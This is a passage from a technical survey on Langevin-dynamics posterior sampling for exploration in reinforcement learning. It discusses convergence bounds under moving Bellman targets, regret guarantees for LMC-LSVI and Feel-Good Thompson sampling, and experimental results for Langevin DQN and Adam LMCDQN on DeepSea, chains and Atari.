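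The spectral gap $\lambda_*$ determines how fast the diffusion moves between the valleys. Raginsky and colleagues prove only that $1/\lambda_*$ is at most exponential in $\beta + d$, an estimate they call very conservative. The dependence on the number of weights $d$ might be much weaker in a particular problem, but the exponential dependence on $\beta$ is unavoidable when the loss has several minima.

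As a rough rule, the waiting time to cross a ridge of height $\Delta$ grows as $\exp(\beta\Delta)$. At the Bayesian temperature for a million transitions, $\beta = 500{,}000$, a ridge of only 0.0001 in the average loss makes this factor $5\times10^{21}$. The later *Global Convergence of Langevin Dynamics Based Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization* (2017) shows that fewer steps are enough for a given accuracy, but the spectral gap in its bound is also exponentially small in the number of weights.

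A sampler may not need to reach every mode of the posterior over the critic's weights. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the Q-function, so missing the swapped copy doesn't affect the agent's uncertainty estimate. The estimate is wrong only if the missed modes give different Q-values.

### What moving targets do to the bounds

All these results assume a fixed loss, so none of the bounds covers a critic whose targets change whenever its target network does. This problem is separate from whether Bellman targets are ordinary data. The one-weight model gives an idea of the consequences of changing targets.

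Suppose that the agent is improving, and that the value at the bottom of the bowl rises by $v$ with every update. The weight then trails behind it by an average of

$$\frac{v}{\eta C}.$$

If the buffer holds a million transitions, $C = 2$, $\eta = 0.001$, and the true value rises by 1 over 100,000 updates, the samples lag by 0.005, which is five posterior standard deviations. Smaller steps are the standard way to reduce discretization error and minibatch noise, but they make the samples lag further behind moving targets. Reducing the step size to 0.0001 makes the lag ten times as large. Chen and colleagues prove that decreasing the step size over time removes the bias entirely in the long run if the target is fixed, but a critic with shrinking steps would eventually stop following its moving targets.

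A second effect remains even after the average values have stopped changing. In the two-state example, "continue" leads from A to B, and "right" is the uncertain action in B. Let the critic be a table, and let the target for "continue" be $\gamma$ times the *current* sampled value of "right". As the sampler moves the value of "right" up and down, the value of "continue" follows with a delay. If the data pull on "continue" $a$ times as strongly as on "right", then for small steps

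$$\text{Var}(\text{continue}) = \text{its own variance} + \frac{a}{1+a}\,\gamma^2\,\text{Var}(\text{right}).$$

RLSVI, which solves each regression completely, would pass back the full $\gamma^2\,\text{Var}(\text{right})$. In the original example the agent has tried "continue" ten thousand times and "right" once, so $a = 10{,}000$ and almost no variance is lost. If it had tried both equally often, half of the variance would be lost, and if it had tried "continue" a tenth as often as "right", 91 percent would be lost. A target network that slowly averages past weights reduces the fluctuations further. So a moving target can still pass uncertainty back, but how much depends on how fast different parts of the critic learn.

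This example also breaks the more basic assumption that the updates are the gradient of some loss. The value of "right" affects the update of "continue", but not the other way round, and a gradient would require the two influences to be equal. The sampler therefore does not target $\exp(-\beta L)$ for any loss $L$. Freezing the target network restores a proper loss, but only until the targets next change.

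Ergodicity can also fail. Consider a critic with one weight that assigns the value $\theta$ to one state and $2\theta$ to the next, with no reward. Suppose the agent trains only on this transition and computes the target from its current weights. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is $1.8\,\theta$, which is farther from zero than the prediction. Each update on the squared error multiplies $\theta$ by $1 + 1.6\,\eta$, so the weight grows without bound and has no stationary distribution. In terms of the one-weight model, the curvature is $-1.6$. Sufficient weight decay would prevent this, but the prior's effect on the averaged loss weakens as data accumulates. In *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that combining neural networks with learning from Bellman targets can lead to divergence, but they prove convergence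 for a class of networks.

The condition of unbiased gradients is the easiest to satisfy when the targets are frozen, because a uniformly drawn minibatch then gives an unbiased gradient of the regression loss. But an error in the targets has the same effect as a biased gradient. If every target is too high by 0.1, perhaps because it uses the maximum over noisy estimates, the gradient in the slot-machine example is off by 0.2 and the samples are off by 0.1.

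The bounds of Raginsky and colleagues, and those for a single bowl, require the loss to be smooth, with an upper limit on its curvature. A network with ReLU units violates this because it has kinks where its gradient jumps. Smooth activations would remove the kinks, but the curvature of the squared error would still have no upper limit as the weights grow, because the output of a network with several layers involves products of weights. The lack of a limit may not matter much in practice if the weights stay in a moderate range.

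### Proving convergence for value learning

Shih and Liang (2024), in *Fast Value Tracking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to prove convergence for value learning itself. Their method, Langevinized Kalman Temporal-Difference (LKTD), builds on the Kalman filter, a classic algorithm for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements. The weights are the changing quantity, and each reward is a measurement of

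$$Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma\,Q_\theta(s',a'),$$

where $a'$ is the next action the agent takes. Like the approach of Ho and colleagues, this treats the observed reward as the data instead of the Bellman target.

Earlier Kalman methods for value learning stored a covariance matrix with one row and column per weight, and replaced the network with a linear approximation. LKTD avoids both. For each measurement, it adds an extra variable that is a noisy version of the network's prediction. Each update moves the weights and these variables by a Langevin step, then uses the Kalman formula to correct the extra variables towards the observed rewards. Shih and Liang show that this is a preconditioned form of SGLD. By default, they repeat the two operations five times per batch.

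An agent can collect data forever, so its posterior would eventually shrink to a point. To prevent this, Shih and Liang fix a "pseudo-population size" $N$, and the sampler behaves as if it had $N$ observations. They describe $N$ as a trade-off between optimization and sampling. By choosing $N$, the user also decides how wide the distribution is in the long run, however much data the agent has collected.

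The convergence theorem assumes that the environment is stationary and that, for any fixed weights, the agent's transitions come from a unique stationary distribution. It also requires the average update to be the gradient of some function, and the update to vary smoothly with the weights, satisfy the dissipativity condition and have limited noise. The gradient condition is demanding, although Shih and Liang call all these conditions mild. The weights determine the agent's policy, which determines the data over which the update is averaged. Even if the update for each transition is a gradient, the average over a distribution that changes with the weights generally isn't.

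The bound follows Raginsky and colleagues, with step sizes that shrink as a power of time. One term decays, but another grows with the number of steps. The bound as printed therefore does not show that the distance to the target goes to zero in a long run, although Shih and Liang conclude this from it.

A second theorem covers replay buffers that hold the transitions from the last $R$ updates. Old transitions come from older policies, so they bias the gradient, but the bias fades because the weights change less and less. The proof treats the mean squared change in the weights per update as proportional to the square of the step size $\epsilon$, but the Langevin noise alone contributes a term proportional to $\epsilon$. With this corrected, the bias still vanishes, but more slowly. If the step size falls as the inverse square root of the number of updates, the corrected argument gives a bias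 of order $T^{-1/4}$ after $T$ updates, instead of roughly $T^{-1/2}$. For a million updates, $T^{-1/4}$ is about 0.03, while $T^{-1/2}$ is 0.001, or about 0.01 with the logarithmic factor in the original bound.

Shih and Liang tested the method on a grid of 100 cells, where the agent walks from one corner to the opposite corner and receives a reward of about −1 for each step. They ran each algorithm 100 times for a million steps, and used the last 3,000 sets of weights to form a 95 percent interval for each Q-value. They counted how often the interval contained the true value, which they could compute by simulation. The table gives averages for the action "east", with $N = 2{,}500$ for the two samplers.

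| Method | Coverage | Average interval width | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LKTD | 94% | 0.35 | 0.0003 |
| SGLD | 94% | 0.39 | 0.0003 |
| QR-DQN | 86% | 0.40 | 0.006 |
| DQN | 41% | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 38% | 0.19 | 0.11 |

Plain SGLD did as well as LKTD, so the Kalman correction was not necessary for good coverage. We learn little about uncertainty from the comparison with DQN, because DQN's successive weights are not meant to be posterior samples.

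The intervals also do not seem to measure posterior width. If they did, making $N$ four times as large should halve them. When Shih and Liang raised $N$ from 2,500 to 10,000, LKTD's intervals shrank by only 11 percent and SGLD's by 14 percent. In the one-weight formula, part of the variance falls as $1/N$ and another part, from minibatch noise, does not depend on $N$, which may explain why the intervals shrank so little. Fitting these two parts to LKTD's widths suggests that the constant part makes up about 70 percent of the variance at $N = 2{,}500$ and 90 percent at $N = 10{,}000$. Changes in the policy and targets could also contribute to the constant part.

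The intervals were also wide compared with the errors. A width of 0.35 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09, while the averaged Q-values were typically wrong by only 0.02. Intervals this wide should contain the true value nearly every time, so the 94 percent probably combines many cells whose intervals are too wide with a few whose intervals are too narrow. Shih and Liang evaluated only "north" and "east", the two actions that lead towards the goal. They left out "south" and "west" because the agent had too little data on them, but epistemic uncertainty should be largest for those actions.

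On four standard control tasks, with 100 runs each, LKTD received consistently more reward than DQN and slightly more than QR-DQN. For these tasks, Shih and Liang switched to ordinary DQN targets and kept $\epsilon$-greedy exploration. They say that for the first theorem to cover this version, the updates would need suitable constraints.

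## Does Langevin sampling guarantee efficient exploration?

An agent can choose good actions even when its sampler approximates the posterior poorly, because it only needs samples that let it rank the actions sensibly. Theorists judge exploration by regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with acting optimally from the start. An agent whose regret grows in proportion to time keeps making mistakes at the same rate, but if regret grows more slowly, for instance as the square root of time, the average loss per step falls towards zero. Langevin samplers have guarantees of this slower growth for bandits and for environments with a simple linear structure. These guarantees depend on how the sampling error behaves as data accumulates.

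### Small errors that never go away

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, found that Thompson sampling can fail to learn even if its draws always come from a distribution within a small, fixed distance of the posterior. It can fail in two opposite ways, even with only two arms. Let $\Pi$ be the posterior and $Q$ the distribution the agent samples from, and measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which depends on the order of its arguments.

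In one construction, the agent explores too much because its approximate posterior $Q$ understates the probability that the better arm is better. $Q$ takes this probability from the exact posterior $\Pi$, divides it by a factor $r$ slightly above 1, and assigns the remainder to the worse arm. The divergence $\text{KL}(\Pi\,\|\,Q)$ never exceeds $\ln r$, but the agent plays the worse arm in at least a fraction $1-1/r$ of rounds. With an error of 0.01, this fraction is about 1 percent, and it never shrinks. If the arms' average payouts differ by 0.1, the agent loses about 1,000 in total payout over a million rounds.

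In the other case, the agent explores too little. Suppose arm 1 is better, but the prior gives a 99 percent chance that arm 2 is. If the agent samples only from the part of the posterior where arm 2 is better, it never plays arm 1. The divergence $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$ is still only $-\ln 0.99$, again about 0.01. Phan and colleagues choose a prior under which plays of arm 2 reveal nothing about the difference between the arms. The posterior probability that arm 2 is better therefore remains 99 percent even after a million rounds, and the error stays too small to reveal the problem.

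An agent that explores too little can be corrected by having it occasionally pick an arm at random. In round $t$, it does this with a probability that falls towards zero but has an infinite sum over all rounds, such as $1/t$. This adds only about 14 random plays in a million rounds, but over time these plays make the true posterior concentrate on the best arm. $Q$ must then concentrate there too, because $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$ becomes very large if $Q$ keeps much probability where $\Pi$ has almost none. Under standard conditions on the prior and the rewards, Phan and colleagues prove that regret then grows more slowly than the number of rounds, even if the permitted error is a large constant.

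Random plays do not help an agent that already explores too much. In simulations with two Gaussian arms, Phan and colleagues multiplied the posterior's standard deviation by 4.5 or by 0.3. Both changes increased the regret over 100 rounds, averaged over 1,000 runs, but random plays reduced it only when the factor was 0.3. Random plays also helped a five-member ensemble on a bandit with 50 arms.

A Langevin agent can explore too little or too much. A chain that mixes slowly may stay for a long time among weights that undervalue an untried action, which leaves the agent with little reason to try it. SGLD with a constant step size explores too much because the spread of its samples stops narrowing, at about 0.002 in the slot-machine example. If two machines' average payouts differ by 0.002, an agent with that spread picks the worse one in 24 percent of rounds, however long it plays.

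### Value iteration with Langevin noise

In *Provable and Practical*, Ishfaq and colleagues prove a regret bound for Langevin Monte Carlo Least-Squares Value Iteration (LMC-LSVI). The bound applies to linear MDPs, in which a known list of $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$ determines the rewards and transition probabilities at each step $h$ of an episode:

$$r_h(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \theta_h, \qquad P_h(s'\mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \mu_h(s').$$

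The agent does not know $\theta_h$ or $\mu_h$. The tabular setting is a special case, with one feature for each state-action pair. The assumption makes the one-step Bellman update of *any* value function linear in the features, so a linear regression can always represent that update.

Before episode $k$, the algorithm works backwards through the $H$ steps as RLSVI does, but with noisy gradient descent in place of the direct Gaussian draw. At step $h$, its loss is

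$$L_h(w) = \sum_{i<k}\left(r_i + \max_{a'} Q_{h+1}(s_i',a') - \phi_i^\top w\right)^2 + \|w\|^2,$$

where $Q_{h+1}$ is the Q-function already drawn for the following step. The algorithm takes $J$ Langevin steps with full gradients, starting from the previous episode's weights, and then clips the Q-values to the range of rewards still available.

In the linear case, the result is still exactly Gaussian. Let $\Lambda = I + \sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top$, let $\hat w$ be the minimizer of the loss, and let $A = I - 2\eta\Lambda$. The gradient is $2\Lambda(w-\hat w)$, so $J$ steps from $w_0$ give

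$$w_J = A^J w_0 + (I - A^J)\,\hat w + \sqrt{\tfrac{2\eta}{\beta}}\sum_{l=0}^{J-1} A^l z_{J-l}.$$

With the data and targets held fixed, this is a constant plus a sum of Gaussian vectors. After many steps, its mean approaches $\hat w$ and its covariance approaches $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\Lambda^{-1}(I+A)^{-1}$, which is close to the target covariance $\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Lambda^{-1}$ when the step size is small. At the step size in the theorem, the variance is a third too large in the steepest direction and nearly exact in very flat directions, which the agent has explored least.

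### From noise to a regret bound

The proof measures the agent's ignorance of a state-action pair by

$$\|\phi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}} = \sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda^{-1}\phi}.$$

Ishfaq and colleagues show that, with high probability, the fitted value $\phi^\top\hat w$ differs from the true one-step update by at most $H\sqrt d\,\|\phi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$, up to constant and logarithmic factors. In the tabular case, $\|\phi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$ is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$ after $n$ visits to the state-action pair.

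They then choose $\beta$ so that the noise is at least as wide as this possible error. A Gaussian draw lands more than one standard deviation above its mean about 16 percent of the time, so a drawn value is at least as high as the true update with a probability that has a lower bound of 0.121, however large the problem. However, noise of size $H\sqrt d$ in each of $d$ directions can add up, so a drawn value may overshoot by as much as a multiple of $Hd\,\|\phi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$.

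If the drawn values are never too low, the agent's regret is at most the total overshoot along the paths it actually takes, apart from smaller random fluctuations. This total cannot grow too fast, because each visit reduces the agent's ignorance of similar pairs. Over $K$ episodes, the squares of $\|\phi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$ at each step add up to at most $2d\ln(1+K)$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the norms themselves add up to at most $\sqrt{2dK\ln(1+K)}$. There are $H$ steps per episode and $T = HK$ steps in all. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is therefore at most

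$$Hd \cdot H \cdot \sqrt{dK} = d^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{T}.$$

The known lower bound is $dH\sqrt T$, meaning that every algorithm loses at least that much on some linear MDP. The gap is a factor of $\sqrt{dH}$, which is 10 for ten features and ten steps per episode.

With rewards between 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than $T$, so a bound is uninformative until it falls below $T$. The table gives the bounds that Ishfaq and colleagues compare and the number of steps at which each falls below $T$ for $d = H = 10$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

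| Algorithm | How it explores | Regret bound | Steps before the bound is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELEANOR | Optimism, impractical to compute | $dH^{3/2}\sqrt T$ | 100,000 |
| LSVI-UCB | Exploration bonuses | $d^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt T$ | 1 million |
| LMC-LSVI | Langevin noise | $d^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt T$ | 1 million |
| OPT-RLSVI | Gaussian noise | $d^2H^2\sqrt T$ | 100 million |

### What the theorem asks for

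The theorem requires $J = 2\kappa\ln(4HKd)$ Langevin steps for each regression, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $\Lambda$. These steps reduce the influence of the previous episode's weights to at most $1/(4HKd)$. With features of length at most 1, $\kappa$ can be as large as the number of episodes so far, and it is large when the agent knows some feature directions well and others hardly at all. For $\kappa = 1{,}000$, $H = 10$, $K = 1{,}000$ and $d = 10$, the formula gives about 26,000 updates for each of an episode's ten time steps, all done before the episode starts. If $\kappa$ grows in proportion to the number of episodes, the full run needs about 130 million updates for 10,000 actions.

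The noise is also very large. The proof sets $1/\sqrt\beta = 10H\sqrt d\,C + 8/3$, where $C$ is a logarithmic factor. In the same example, with a failure probability of 0.2, $C$ is a little over 5 and $1/\sqrt\beta$ is about 1,700. In Bayesian terms, the agent treats every target as if its error had a standard deviation of about 1,200, although returns lie between 0 and 10. Even a table entry tried in all 1,000 episodes would have noise with a standard deviation of about 40. Clipping would turn about nine in ten of these draws into the lowest or highest possible value, so the agent would behave almost at random. A user can lower the noise to get a useful agent, but then the proof of optimism no longer applies.

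The theorem also requires a failure probability above 0.121, which limits the stated confidence to about 88 percent. Even this figure seems to come from an error. The lemma shows that a draw is optimistic with probability *at least* 0.121, but the final step of the proof subtracts 0.121 as though it were the probability that optimism *fails*. Under the lemma, that probability could be as high as 0.879. The regret bound may still be true, since an agent can recover from some pessimistic draws, but the proof would need another argument.

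Ishfaq and colleagues suggest keeping $M$ draws and using the highest Q-value among them, which would remove the cap. If the draws fail independently, all of them fail with probability $0.879^M$. To keep the chance of any failure in $HK = 10{,}000$ regressions below 0.05, the agent needs

$$M \ge \frac{\ln(10{,}000/0.05)}{-\ln 0.879} \approx 95.$$

Each draw needs its own chain, which increases the number of updates from 26,000 to about 2.5 million. Taking the maximum of the draws also turns Thompson sampling into an optimistic algorithm, with the noise acting as an exploration bonus.

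Even 95 draws are enough for only one state-action pair per regression. In *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, Lin, Asad and colleagues (2026) point out that a single Langevin draw is optimistic with constant probability only at a fixed pair. To ensure optimism at all pairs at once, their proof uses a number of draws proportional to $d$, up to logarithms. This raises the possible overshoot from $Hd$ to $Hd^{3/2}$ times the feature norm, and the same sum then gives a regret of order $d^2H^{3/2}\sqrt T$.

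### An optimistic prior

Feel-Good Thompson sampling makes the agent optimistic by changing the distribution it samples from, instead of by adding wide noise. It multiplies the posterior by $\exp\left(\lambda \max_a Q_1(s_1,a)\right)$, which favors weights that predict a high return from the episode's first state, $s_1$. Earlier analyses assumed that the agent could sample exactly from this distribution. In *More Efficient Randomized Exploration*, Ishfaq and colleagues replace exact sampling with Langevin Monte Carlo or its underdamped version, which uses momentum.

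Their main theorem splits the regret into what exact sampling would cost and what the sampler adds. Let $\delta_k$ be the total variation distance between the sampled and the target distribution in episode $k$, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}] \le R_{\text{exact}} + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(c\,(k-1) + b\right)\delta_k,$$

where $b$ is slightly more than the highest possible Q-value and $c$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt K$ with the recommended settings. An error of order $1/k$ keeps the added regret at order $\sqrt K$. A constant error makes this part of the bound grow faster than $K$, so the bound promises nothing, which fits the failures that Phan and colleagues constructed. Early draws can be rough, because the sampler's error matters more as the agent relies on its estimates.

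The theorem covers general classes of bounded Q-functions, provided that the class contains the optimal Q-function and the Bellman update of each of its members. $R_{\text{exact}}$ depends on how well small errors on past data guarantee small errors on new data, and on how much prior probability lies near functions that satisfy the Bellman equation. But the theorem takes $\delta_k$ as given, and Ishfaq and colleagues stress that it does not show this error to be small in a general class.

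They bound the error only for linear MDPs. There the regret is $dH^{3/2}\sqrt T$ up to logarithms, a factor of $\sqrt H$ above the lower bound and as good as the impractical ELEANOR. The total number of gradient computations, again up to logarithms, is

$$\frac{\kappa^3K^3H^3}{d} \;\text{ for Langevin Monte Carlo}, \qquad \frac{\kappa^{3/2}K^2H^2}{\sqrt d} \;\text{ with momentum}.$$

For $\kappa = K = 1{,}000$ and $H = d = 10$, these formulas give about $10^{20}$ without momentum and $10^{12}$ with it. Both figures are far higher than the 130 million updates for LMC-LSVI, because this proof requires draws that are close to the target distribution, while the proof for LMC-LSVI only requires a Gaussian with roughly the right center and enough width.

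The calculation also assumes that the curvature of the squared-error loss lies between two positive limits. This assumption doesn't cover the optimistic term, which has a kink wherever the best first action changes. The optimistic term can also slow the sampler by giving the target distribution several peaks, one for each action that might be best.

### Posteriors with several peaks

Jorge, Dimitrakakis and Basu (2024), in *Isoperimetry is All We Need*, replace the assumption of a single bowl with a weaker one, the log-Sobolev inequality. A distribution $\Pi$ satisfies it with constant $\alpha$ if, for every other smooth distribution $\rho$,

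$$\text{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\Pi) \le \frac{1}{2\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\rho\left\|\nabla\ln\frac{\rho}{\Pi}\right\|^2.$$

The Langevin diffusion reduces the divergence on the left at a rate equal to the expectation on the right, so the divergence shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2\alpha t}$. The inequality holds for a single bowl with curvature of at least $\alpha$ and for many distributions with several peaks, though a deep gap between the peaks makes $\alpha$ small.

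Their algorithm, LaPSRL, performs posterior sampling over environment models but replaces the exact draw with a Langevin sampler. If the KL error in episode $l$ is $\varepsilon_l$, the sampler adds regret of order $H\sqrt{\varepsilon_l}$ in that episode. If the error falls as $1/l$, the total added regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes. The regret, averaged over the prior, is then of order $\sqrt{dHT}$ up to logarithms, where $d$ is now the dimension of the state. This bound requires smoothness conditions and an $\alpha$ that grows in proportion to the amount of data.

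Jorge and colleagues show that $\alpha$ grows linearly for log-concave posteriors and for mixtures of them with enough overlap. They conjecture that this holds more generally but could not prove it. They prove that a posterior satisfies the inequality if the prior does and no single observation changes the log-likelihood ratio of two models by more than a constant $\Gamma$. However, the perturbation theorem they use allows $\alpha$ to shrink by a factor of $e^{2n\Gamma}$ after $n$ observations. With $\Gamma = 0.01$ and 1,000 observations, that factor is nearly 500 million, and the computation their sampler needs grows as $1/\alpha^2$. When $\alpha$ does not grow linearly, they can still obtain regret of order $T^{3/4}$, but this result requires exact draws and an isoperimetric data distribution.

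### One update per reward

The algorithms above restart or continue an inner chain before every episode and run it until it is close enough to a new target. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective*, avoid this in bandits with a single update per reward. After the $n$-th reward $X_n$ from an arm, the arm's parameters become

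$$\theta_n = \theta_{n-1} + h_n\nabla_\theta\ln p(X_n\mid\theta_{n-1}) + h_n\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{h}}\;\xi_n,$$

where $\xi_n$ is standard Gaussian noise, $h$ is fixed and the effective step $h_n$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Suppose the payouts are Gaussian with variance 1 and $h_n = 1/n$. Then $\theta_n$ is simply the average of all past rewards, each with its own added noise of variance $2/h$. Old rewards keep their influence without any storage, and the noise averages out at the same rate as the randomness of the payouts.

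Wang and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{NT}$, up to logarithmic factors, for $N$ arms over $T$ rounds, assuming that the likelihood is log-concave and smooth. This is nearly the best possible. Their proof is simpler than earlier ones because the average update always points towards the same true parameter, so they don't have to track a changing posterior. A critic lacks this advantage because its Bellman targets change as it learns.

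The agent also adds fresh Gaussian noise to $\theta_n$, with variance proportional to $1/n$, before comparing the arms. The width of its exploration therefore depends on a count of plays, which is easy to keep for separate arms but not for a network that shares its weights across states.

### An actor-critic guarantee

Lin and colleagues describe their result as the first guarantee of this kind for policy optimization with a Langevin critic. The environment is again a linear MDP. The critic evaluates the current policy instead of taking the maximum over actions. Its Q-value is the highest of several Langevin draws, clipped to the possible range.

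The actor chooses actions with probability proportional to $\exp(x(s,a)^\top\theta)$, where $x$ is a list of $d_x$ policy features. The ideal update multiplies each action's probability by $\exp(\eta\hat Q(s,a))$ and rescales, but the resulting policy may not have this form. Lin and colleagues therefore fit the new exponents by regression on a small set of state-action pairs, chosen to cover the feature space. Earlier methods with comparable guarantees had no separate actor and computed their policies from past critics.

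If the policy features are expressive enough, the number of episodes needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimal return is, up to logarithms,

$$\frac{d^4H^8}{\epsilon^4} \;\text{ on-policy}, \qquad \frac{(d^4+d^2d_x)H^4}{\epsilon^2} \;\text{ off-policy}.$$

Halving the error takes 16 times as many episodes for an on-policy agent, which trains only on fresh data from its current policy, and four times as many for an off-policy agent, which reuses all the data it has collected. With $d = d_x = H = 10$ and an error of 1 on a scale of 10, the formulas give $10^{12}$ episodes for the on-policy agent and about $10^8$ for the off-policy agent. The guarantee applies to a policy picked at random from all those the agent used during training, not to the last one.

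Langevin noise doesn't improve the bound here. The same framework works with conventional exploration bonuses, whose on-policy error width is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$. Lin and colleagues prefer Langevin sampling because it needs no confidence sets and extends more easily to neural networks.

### Neural critics

None of these results guarantees efficient exploration with a neural critic. The proofs for LMC-LSVI and the actor-critic rely on fixed features, but a network's features change during training. Fixed features make the regression loss convex and let $\|\phi\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$ measure the agent's remaining uncertainty. Lin and colleagues note that neural policies would also require new bounds on the actor's fitting error and on the complexity of the policy class.

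The general theorem for Feel-Good Thompson sampling comes closest. It could apply to a class of networks that satisfies its assumptions, but the sampling error would still have to be shown to fall roughly as $1/k$. The available bounds for losses with several local minima can require exponentially many steps in the number of weights. Jorge and colleagues ran LaPSRL on a simulated robot arm, using a neural network as a model of the environment rather than as a critic. It learned quickly, but they acknowledge that the network's posterior may not satisfy the log-Sobolev inequality.

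The deep Q-learning agents that Ishfaq and colleagues built from their two algorithms also use a different sampler from the versions they analysed. The agents use minibatch gradients instead of full gradients and add an Adam-style drift. On Atari games, the 2024 agents make only one Langevin update where the linear theory could require thousands.

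## What happened when Langevin sampling was put into deep agents?

The evidence for using Langevin sampling in deep agents is experimental, because no theorem guarantees efficient exploration with a neural critic. Researchers began in 2020 with small puzzles and one noisy network, then moved on to Atari games, simulated robots and tasks with safety limits. The later agents also have components unrelated to sampling, so it is harder to tell how much of their success comes from the noise.

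### One network on the DeepSea grid

Dwaracherla and Van Roy tested whether an agent could explore deeply with a single network instead of an ensemble. Their agent, Langevin DQN, adds Gaussian noise to every DQN update and drops the $\epsilon$-greedy rule. They compared it with DQN on DeepSea grids of 10 to 20 rows, running each setting five times for 5,000 episodes. A run counted as solved once the agent's total regret fell below 0.8 times the number of episodes, meaning the agent had opened the chest in about a fifth of them.

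DQN did poorly however many updates it made, even with a tuned schedule of random actions. Langevin DQN solved far more of the grids and did better with more updates per environment step. On the 10-row grid, its median learning time was as low as 90 episodes. An agent that presses buttons at random has only a 50% chance of opening the chest there within 710 episodes.

To explain how one changing network can do this, Dwaracherla and Van Roy use an example with four states and episodes of six steps. The agent knows every action well except "down" in state 4, which it has tried once. If the Q-values are in a table, the update for an action with $n$ tries is

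$$Q \leftarrow Q - \frac{\eta\, n}{\sigma^2}\left(Q - \bar y\right) + \sqrt{2\eta}\; z,$$

where $\bar y$ is the average target and $\sigma^2$ the assumed noise variance. With a fixed target and small steps, the value settles into a distribution with variance $\sigma^2/n$. "Down" therefore fluctuates widely, while well-known actions stay close to their targets. As in the two-state example, the fluctuations pass back through the targets to the actions that lead to state 4, and then to earlier ones. In some episodes the whole path looks attractive, and the agent follows it to the end.

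The mechanism may also explain why extra updates help. The agent refreshed its target network every four updates, and with tabular values, each refresh can carry a change back only one row. A change in the last of $N$ rows needs about $4N$ updates to reach the first. With one update per environment step, that takes about four episodes, and by then the noise has altered the lower rows again.

Like Epistemic Value Estimation, Langevin DQN used a leaky ReLU activation. Dwaracherla and Van Roy chose a slope of 0.1 for negative inputs and found that smaller slopes worked but required more updates.

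On the wider bsuite benchmark, Langevin DQN did at least as well as DQN in every category except robustness to reward scale. The tasks in that category multiply the rewards by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, but the agent used the same noise setting for all of them. The right amount of noise depends on the size of the rewards, and the user has to set it manually.

Dwaracherla and Van Roy then combined the noise with an ensemble, in an agent called Ensemble Langevin DQN. Each network has its own noise and randomized prior function, and the agent follows one network per episode. For the same computation, five noisy networks solved more DeepSea grids than one network with five times as many updates. They also outperformed Bootstrapped DQN with five networks, and with enough updates they did about as well as Bootstrapped DQN with 20.

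Extra updates did not help Bootstrapped DQN, probably because an ordinary network that already fits its data has little left to change, while a noisy one keeps producing new hypotheses. Both ensembles had prior functions of the same size, so the comparison is fairly well controlled, except that each bootstrapped network trained on a random half of the transitions and each noisy network trained on all of them.

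### Chains and Atari games

Ishfaq and colleagues turned their linear algorithm, LMC-LSVI, into a deep agent called Adam LMCDQN. It trains a Q-network with aSGLD, the sampler that adds an Adam-style bias term to the gradient, and always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

Ishfaq and colleagues first tested Adam LMCDQN on a chain of $N$ states. The agent starts in the second state and moves left or right. The first state gives a reward of 0.001 and the last gives 1, and an episode lasts $N+9$ steps, so the best possible return is 10. They used chains of 25, 50, 75 and 100 states, with 20 runs for each agent. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, or about 900 episodes on the longest chain. As the chains got longer, the returns of Bootstrapped DQN and NoisyNet dropped quickly, while Adam LMCDQN kept performing well.

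However, Ishfaq and colleagues tuned Adam LMCDQN more extensively than DQN. They searched over seven learning rates for DQN, but up to 420 combinations of settings for Adam LMCDQN, because they also varied the bias factor (three values), the inverse temperature (five) and the number of updates (four). The chain is also easier than DeepSea in one respect. The same action moves the agent right in every state, so a network that happens to prefer it in one state will probably prefer it in others.

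The second test used eight Atari games that are hard to explore, five of them with sparse rewards. Each agent trained for 50 million frames, or 12.5 million steps, in five runs per game. The seven baselines were Double DQN, Prioritized DQN, C51, QR-DQN, IQN, Bootstrapped DQN and NoisyNet. Adam LMCDQN was competitive overall and had a strong advantage in two of the sparse-reward games, Gravitar and Venture. Ishfaq and colleagues took the results for all the baselines except Bootstrapped DQN and NoisyNet from a public collection, so differences in implementation may have affected the comparison.

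Adam LMCDQN took four Langevin steps at a time on the chains and one on Atari, where more would have made training too slow. Results on small problems suggest that far fewer steps are needed than the thousands in the theory. In a 12-state version of RiverSwim, the linear algorithm quickly learned a nearly optimal policy with relatively few steps per episode.

Ishfaq and colleagues also ran Langevin DQN on six of the Atari games. Adam LMCDQN usually did better in the games with sparse rewards (Gravitar, Solaris and Venture), and the two were about equal in Alien, H.E.R.O. and Qbert. Both agents add Langevin noise, so the difference must come from how they use the gradient or from tuning. In Qbert, performance depended heavily on the bias factor, which sets the strength of the Adam-style push, and a value of 0.1 worked well there and in the other games. Removing the double Q-networks, a standard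 device against overestimation, made Adam LMCDQN only slightly worse.

In 2024, Ishfaq and colleagues added momentum, the optimistic Feel-Good term, or both to deep agents that use Langevin sampling. The resulting agents significantly outperformed strong baselines on tasks that require deep exploration, and matched or beat them on several hard Atari games. The analysis of the momentum sampler relies on an exact formula that requires a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of weights. A network with a million weights would need around $10^{18}$ operations per update, so the deep agents use a cruder approximation.

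### Simulated robots

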